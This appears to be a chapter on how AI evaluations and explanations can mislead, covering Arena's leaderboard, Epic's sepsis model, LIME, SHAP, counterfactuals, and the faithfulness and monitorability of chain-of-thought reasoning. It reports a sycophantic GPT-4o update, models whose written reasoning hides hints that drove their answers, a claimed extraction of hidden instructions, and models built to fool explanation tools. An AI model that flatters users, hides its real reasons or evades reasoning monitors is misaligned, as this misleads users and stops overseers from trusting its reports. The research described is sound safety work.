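Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was due to chance. That does not answer the criticism, because publishing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance is misleading. Its better reply was that people keep voting after a model's release. Those votes played no part in choosing the variant, so they pull its score back towards the true one. If there are as many new votes as old ones, they remove half of the expected error. Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and objected that a larger figure from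 Singh and colleagues' simulation rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It also pointed out that picking the best variant is a real improvement when variants differ in quality, which is fair, although the improvement may be specific to what Arena's voters like.

Private testing also gives a developer more of visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that the result might not carry over to human voters, because the test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and a language model as the judge.

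Several of the people who found the private tests had a stake in the matter because they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They learned of the tests after asking why visitors saw one of their models so seldom. To count the variants, the group collected about 5,800 contests from the site and recorded how the unnamed models identified themselves. Arena says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but it agreed to state explicitly that developers could test several variants.

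Only Arena could change the rules, and it has changed some. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Developers may still test several variants. Singh and colleagues had recommended that developers be required to publish the scores of variants they drop, but the policy does not require this, so readers still cannot tell how many variants were tested before a published score.

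### Limitations

A hospital can ask whether a model's test results are likely to hold for its own patients if it knows how the developer defined the disease and which patients were in the test. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that can kill quickly. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

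Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in only 12% of them.

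Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. It used the diagnoses hospitals billed for, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore got credit for identifying patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Later research at Michigan, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

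Epic told Fierce Healthcare that Michigan had chosen a low threshold for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it could not have changed the 0.63, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its full formula, its inputs and its accuracy figures. The formula was a weighted sum, like the simple credit model, so a hospital could have used it to work out why any patient got a particular score, but not how many cases the model missed. The researchers found that out because they had thousands of their own patients' records, the model's scores for those patients, and the statistical skill to compare the two.

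Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and measured scores of 0.82 to 0.92, which largely supported the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Such results attract less attention than failures, which is another reason well-known cases can mislead. In the same study, the original version scored from 0.65 to 0.84 depending on the health system, so one hospital might have found Epic's first claim accurate while another found the model nearly useless. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after researchers published its failings.

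Epic knew how it had defined sepsis and could have warned hospitals about the consequences, but sometimes the developer has not measured the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After widespread complaints (VentureBeat, 2025), OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

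OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how an update made its model flatter users. During training, a model produces answers, and the developer adjusts it to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main rating that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

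Users could see the model's sycophancy in their own conversations, without any disclosure from OpenAI. But disclosure helped critics show that the behavior violated the company's own standards. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and rules out sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the spec. Outsiders still could not work out what had gone wrong in training. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after the reversal, but those instructions would not show how OpenAI had changed the ratings.

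The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on the cause. The account is detailed, and the company's admission that it overruled its own testers makes it more believable, but nobody outside can see the testers' comments or repeat the training. OpenAI also admitted that it had put too little in its release notes, and promised to list known limitations even for small updates. Such a list might not have helped in April, when the company had no measurement of flattery to report. It could have published its testers' doubts so that users knew what to watch for, but only OpenAI could withdraw the update. It had a strong reason to act quickly because the people complaining were its customers, whereas patients whose sepsis Epic's model missed were unlikely to know that it had scored them.

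## Tests of methods that explain opaque models

A hospital could work out from the formula of Epic's first sepsis model why any patient got a particular score. A neural network has no such readable formula, so a bank that uses one as its credit model has to rely on post hoc explanations. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, all run the model on altered inputs and record how its output changes. They answer different questions, though, and much of the trouble with them comes from people treating the answer to one question as the answer to another.

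### LIME: a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the opaque model's outputs. To explain why the bank's network refused an applicant, a program first makes up several thousand applicants by altering her details at random, and runs the network on each of them. It then fits a weighted sum, like the simple credit model, that imitates the network's scores as closely as possible. The made-up applicants who most resemble her count for most. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that minimises

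Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here f(z) is the network's score for the made-up applicant z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like her. The program limits g to a few features, and their weights in g are the explanation. A short enough piece of a curve looks straight, so a weighted sum can describe the network well for people like her even if it would be very inaccurate for applicants in general.

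LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of its test cases right. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would have failed on text from other sources, despite its high test accuracy.

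The method also has limits that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. If the network's behaviour is very uneven even among applicants close to her, no weighted sum will fit it. For images, LIME switches patches of the picture on and off, so it cannot explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because the whole photograph is brownish. Someone must also decide how quickly π(z) shrinks, and so who counts as similar to her. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out that the explanation itself is uncertain because the made-up applicants are random.

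### SHAP: shares of a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group of players earn together.

Suppose the bank's network gives a risk score, with higher scores worse, and uses only income and debt. The applicant scores 80. A reference customer, whom the bank uses for comparison, scores 20. The network cannot run with a feature missing, so "income only" means the applicant's income combined with the reference customer's debt, and that combination scores 30. Her debt with the reference customer's income scores 50. The effect of each feature depends on which one the program adds first:

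| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Debt first | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Average | 20 | 40 |

The Shapley value is the average over the orders, so income receives 20 and debt 40. Together they make up the 60 points between the reference customer and the applicant. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

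where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in it, and v is the score when the applicant's own values fill that set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features have 1,024 possible sets, and the number doubles with each further feature, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way to assign additive shares that has three properties: the shares account for the whole prediction, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Their proof determines how to divide the 60 points, but not whom to compare the applicant with.

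Suppose the bank picks a different reference customer, who has the same income as the first but heavier debt, and scores 40. The applicant's income with this customer's debt scores 60. Her debt with this customer's income still scores 50, and her own score is still 80. Income now adds 20 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 25. Debt adds 10 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 15. Changing only the reference customer has changed the main reason for her score from debt to income, and both answers are correct.

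These methods also require a choice about how to fill in missing features. The example used the reference customer's values, which may produce combinations that few real people have, such as a very low income and a rich person's mortgage. Another version estimates the missing features from the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and income and debt are not. Their survey of such methods found none free of assumptions like these, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a published explanation. If a refusal letter gives "debt" as the main reason without saying whom the applicant was compared with, the applicant lacks information needed to interpret that reason.

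### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have altered the outcome. The example in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have received it on £45,000. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for altered details x′ that minimise

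λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the desired result y′, and d measures how far the altered details are from the real ones, x. The program raises λ step by step, giving the first part more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

The smallest change depends on the distance measure, d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The network predicted above-average grades for a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. They looked for the smallest change that would have made the prediction average. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. Exam scores vary much more than grade averages, so a huge change in grades had counted as a small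 one. They then divided each change by the typical spread of that feature and added up the absolute values, which tends to leave most features unchanged. The answer became an exam score of 32.4 with the same grades.

For two Black students in the same test, the closest counterfactual included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Race may still have affected a decision when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only one way to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

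Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is an advantage over LIME and SHAP. If the bank enters the applicant's details with an income of £45,000 and the network approves her, the statement is true of that network. But it may not help her, because she may have no way to earn more, or a different change that the program never reported might have been easier. It will also be out of date if the bank retrains the network before she applies again.

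### Testing explanations without human subjects

Faithfulness is hard to test because there is no known correct explanation of an opaque model to compare against. The bank uses LIME because it doesn't already know what produced the score. Experiments with people can measure whether explanations improve decisions, but people can find a false explanation convincing. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need only models and computers.

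One approach is to change what a model has learned and check whether the explanation changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps this way. These are heat maps that mark which pixels influenced an image classifier's output. In the first test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, until all the weights were random. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that accurately reflects how it classifies images should look different from a map for a properly trained network.

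Guided backpropagation, a method that produces crisp outlines of objects, gave almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. The plain gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did a method called GradCAM. Integrated gradients, a popular method related to SHAP, had mixed results. Randomisation scrambled which pixels its maps showed as counting for and against the label, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. An engineer who judged the map by its appearance could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation of a randomised network.

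These results are from 2018, and later work has narrowed their scope. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the task. In images of two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation picked out the right object and passed the modified tests. A method that fails on ordinary photographs, where the object fills the frame and its outline is a fair guess at what matters, may therefore still work on other tasks. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a map that changes when the network does must depend on the network somehow but could still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

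Another test deletes the features that an explanation marks as important, retrains the model without them, and measures how much accuracy it loses. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods were no better than random choice at finding important features, and their ranking varied between datasets. The article also describes a 2022 comparison in which seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. That is a reason not to use saliency maps for this task, but it doesn't show whether the maps are faithful to the model, because a faithful map should highlight the wrong area if the model relies on that area.

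Researchers can also test explanation methods on models built to behave in known ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies small models of this kind, with matching data, so that a tester can compare an explanation with what the model really does. This checks faithfulness directly, but the models are simple and artificial, so a method that explains them correctly may fail on a large network.

All of these tests assume that the developer is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer could build a model that discriminates by race or sex while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A regulator can avoid being deceived by comparing the model's decisions on real applicants from different groups.

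### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had received two explanations of a loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

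Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, disagreed on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on data about loan applicants, which had 20 features, than on data about criminal defendants, which had seven. They also usually disagreed more about neural networks than about simple weighted sums. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the 11 top words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, while two methods that rank single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001). When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

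Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. One method gave conflicting reasons depending on which of the two reference customers it used, and Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such choices. But an applicant who gets only one explanation cannot know that another was available, and a bank could pick the one that suited it.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful to the model either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different methods give similar explanations. This removes the conflict, but methods that agree can all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns.

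More recent work has traced some disagreement between explanations to the models themselves, so better explanation methods cannot remove it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied one method, SHAP, to different types of model and found that models that made the same predictions still had different explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once be faithful to the model, remain stable when the developer retrains it, and include every feature. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

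Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so two models can predict equally well while one relies more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking of the features by importance must then either be unstable, changing from one model to the other, or be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. Caraker and colleagues say that if a lender retrained such a model 20 times from different random starting points, SHAP could rank income first about half the time, so chance would determine the main reason given in a refusal letter. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

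Their fix is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values, which brings reversals below 1% and shows a tie where the features are interchangeable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead gives a single share to a whole group of related features. An average over 25 models is a good guide to what matters for predicting default, but a worse guide to why the bank refused this applicant, because the bank used only one of those models, and that one may have relied heavily on her income.

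### What feature shares cannot establish

The applicant will probably read a large share for debt as advice to pay some of it off. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference is unsafe. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average for the reference group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. They showed that for models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, someone who sees only the shares may be no better than chance at predicting how the model would respond to a change in a feature.

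A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the risk score depends only on debt as a percentage of income. The applicant's debt is 48% and her score is 80, while the reference customers, who owe much less, average 20, so SHAP gives debt a share of 80 − 20 = 60. Two networks could both fit this description, yet at a debt of 45% the first gives a score of 75 and the second, because of some quirk in what it learned, gives 85. Paying off a little debt would lower her risk score with the first network and raise it with the second, but debt's share is 60 in both. The share comes from comparing her with customers who owe much less, whereas her question is about the effect of a small change in her own debt.

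The theorem describes the worst case, so the methods might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. For each of 20 test cases, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range, recorded how the network's output changed, and checked whether the shares would have predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit records. Every method was close to guessing on images. All of the methods get the answer right for models that are weighted sums, which hardly need explaining.

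Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and testing it directly by running the model many times. For example, someone might test whether a classifier responds to ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do this quickly, but the tester needs access to the model. An applicant who wants reliable advice therefore depends on the bank to run the tests or let somebody else run them.

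### Interpretable models instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also argues for interpretable models on the grounds that a post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a person reading it cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

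An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal record, so COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

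Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply it without a computer and can see that it ignores how serious the current charge is. Mistakes are also less likely because there are fewer facts to enter. If clerks enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 facts will contain an error.

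Rudin doubts that the market will lead companies to replace black boxes with interpretable models, because they can charge for a secret model but can hardly charge for one that consists of three rules. One of her proposals would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

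The best-known example supporting Rudin's view is a neural network for pneumonia patients that appeared to have learned that asthma protects them. In the 1990s, a separate system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned it too, although nobody had seen the pattern in the network itself. They knew how to correct the network for asthma but decided against using it because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed.

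In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with 14,199 patients and a newer kind of interpretable model. The model has a separate curve for each feature, such as age, showing how the risk changes with that feature. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up the heights of the curves, plus a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also get care sooner. A doctor can flatten any of these curves without changing the rest of the model. The old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a meeting abstract. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers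 the model good for a health insurer without any curves flattened, but not for treatment decisions.

The example also supports a reply to Rudin about accuracy. On one of the 1990s datasets, the network scored 0.86 on area under the curve, the measure Epic reported for its sepsis model, while logistic regression, the simple weighted sum, scored 0.77. Choosing the readable model would have meant misjudging more patients. On Caruana and colleagues' dataset, the network beat logistic regression by only about 0.02, and the newer model closed most of that gap, scoring 0.857 to logistic regression's 0.843. The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model therefore varied with the data and shrank as interpretable methods improved. However, the newer model has 56 terms. A doctor can check any one of them, but few people could keep them all in mind, and it is debatable whether checking terms one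 at a time still counts as following the calculation.

Correlated features are also a problem for interpretable models. Caraker and colleagues found the problem was most extreme in the lasso, a type of weighted sum that drops features it doesn't need. If income and debt are correlated, the lasso may keep income in one training run and debt in the next. The applicant always gets a faithful reason, but might have got a different one if the bank had trained the model on another day.

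Images are a harder case for Rudin because a single pixel has no meaning to a person, so a weighted sum of pixels is no easier to understand than a network. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one attempt, a classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributed. Its maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed the test that guided backpropagation had failed. But Rudin points out that a map of important regions may explain little. Even an accurate map of which patches mattered doesn't show how the model used them. In one of her examples, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a husky was nearly identical to the map of the evidence that it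 showed a flute.

For text, whether an interpretable model is good enough depends on the task. A weighted sum of word counts may be good enough to sort messages by topic, and anyone can read its weights. No interpretable model can hold a conversation or write a program as well as a large language model, so a rule that forbids black boxes only where an interpretable model performs as well would still allow language models for those tasks. The explanation most people see from these systems is the chain of thought, which the model writes itself.

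## Tests of language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications could ask the model for its reasons instead of using LIME or SHAP. The reply would be clear and specific to the applicant, but it might not be faithful to how the model reached its decision.

### Why a model's account can be wrong

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. A parallel path uses a memorised fact to find the last digit: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it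 had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. A model learns to add as training adjusts its weights in whatever way produces correct answers. It learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. Text about lending often mentions debts and missed payments, so a model that had marked an applicant down for her postcode would have plenty of examples to imitate in writing about her debts instead.

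A chain of thought can affect a model's answer because the model writes it first, unlike an explanation written afterward. Language models produce text in small pieces and calculate each piece from all the text before it, including their own, so a model that has written down an intermediate result can use it later. But the original question also remains available, so a fact in it can influence the answer directly, whether or not the written steps mention it.

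In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the written steps were probably not producing it. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger models ignored it more on most of the tasks, perhaps because they could already answer the questions without working through them.

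### Hint experiments

Researchers can also plant a reason for an answer and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples. In one version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A), which made the models more likely to choose (A) on the new question. In another, the user said that a particular answer seemed right. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

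The models' reasoning changed to fit the biased answers. One question was whether the footballer Wayne Rooney could plausibly have "shot from outside the eighteen", where "the eighteen" means the penalty area. Without the bias, a model wrote that such shots are part of football and called the sentence plausible. When the examples favoured answer (A), "implausible", it wrote that the eighteen was probably a yard line in some other sport. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

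In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted how often its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. The six kinds of hint included an answer suggested by a professor, an answer in the question's metadata, and a note giving the answer and stating that it came from unauthorised access to a system.

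Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the count of switches to a hinted answer needs an adjustment. Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions with four options, each hint pointing to an answer the model had not chosen. The model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions, and to one of the two remaining options on 40. The hint did not cause those 40 switches, which average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 were probably chance too, leaving 180 that the hint caused. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 45 cases, the adjusted rate of mentions is 45/180, or 25%, compared with 22.5% before the adjustment.

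Chen and colleagues found these rates for two models:

| Kind of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| The two kinds that involve misconduct | 20% | 29% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Claude mentioned hints less often than R1 on average, but it mentioned the unauthorised access about twice as often. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. The chains of thought that omitted a hint were longer on average than those that mentioned one, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Training Claude to get more answers right on difficult problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

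These percentages cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so they do not mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning is false. The counts also depend on what the researchers accept as a mention. If a model notes in its chain of thought that the metadata lists C, then works through the problem and chooses C, one marker might call the account honest while another might say it hides how much the metadata mattered.

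*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. It asked models to make the same comparison in both directions, for example whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, but it may give a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed a systematic pattern of this kind on 13% of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed one on 0.04% when it reasoned before answering.

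This is the same Claude model whose explanations left out most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because reversing questions only reveals contradictory reasoning. A model that marked down every applicant from one postcode but always gave their debts as the reason would be consistent. To detect this, the bank would have to run a version of the hint experiment by submitting the same application with different postcodes and reading the stated reasons wherever the decision changed.

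Reasoning models seem to give better accounts of their reasoning than earlier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested three of them, including R1, and found them substantially more faithful than models that do not reason at length, although it used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking text of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with their final answers, and found that a hint may appear in the thinking but not in the answer. Many companies show customers only the answer or a summary of the thinking, so a loan applicant could receive a less faithful account than the one in the model's thinking.

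### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

A chain of thought can leave out a cause of a model's behavior and still be good evidence about what the model is doing. Similarly, a bank's fraud team can find enough in an employee's messages to justify a closer look without knowing all of the employee's motives. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for, roughly, how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence whether an AI system is misbehaving.

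Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should read models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, while accepting that some will go unnoticed. Part of their argument is that a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it produces the next piece of text. For a long enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so at least some of the real calculation passes through the text.

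Copying an answer from metadata takes almost no calculation, so a model can use such a hint without writing anything about it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, therefore repeated the experiment with hints that were harder to use. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* reported that when a model could not work out a hint without writing, its reasoning almost always showed it working the hint out. This is a strong argument against concluding from the hint experiments that reasoning text is worthless, because planning a complicated fraud is more like deciphering a difficult hint than copying a letter from metadata.

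The argument helps the loan applicant much less. Refusing someone because of her postcode takes no more calculation than copying a letter, and a model could do it without writing down any reasoning. Reading the chain of thought therefore works best for overseeing long, difficult tasks and worst for explaining quick decisions about individuals, the decisions people most often want explained.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how much an overseer can learn from a model's written reasoning. They had a second model, the monitor, look for particular behaviour, and scored it by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it let pass. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and passes 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every case catches all the bad ones but scores 0, because it passes none of the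 harmless ones.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could sometimes replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned at greater length, which would have similar ability and be easier to monitor, but the developer would have to pay for the extra computation. Most of the models they tested were fairly monitorable, though none perfectly so.

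### Newer models

Korbak and colleagues warned that this source of evidence might be fragile, and it has since weakened. Their argument about hard problems depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which changes as models improve. Guan and colleagues similarly worried about changes in training methods and data, and about continued scaling (training larger models with more computation). If scaling alone can make reasoning text less informative, developers may find the loss hard to avoid, because scaling is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

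Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, including how much their visible reasoning reveals.

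Reasoning text still has some use, since people will also give models harder problems, some of which will require written steps. But a 2025 result on how informative the text is may be too favourable for a model released in late 2026, so a developer that relies on the text as a safeguard needs to repeat the tests for each new model.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If a model's own words are unreliable, researchers can look for its reasons in its activations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. This work, called interpretability research, is difficult partly because a single unit in a network usually takes part in many unrelated calculations. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5. They then traced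 which features influenced which others when given a question.

The diagram describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing the original model's activations. When given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude correctly answered "Austin", and the diagram indicated that it first identified Texas and then that state's capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They ran a similar test with a medical question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the condition was not named in the question, and Claude suggested asking about disturbed vision, one of its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed those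 features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

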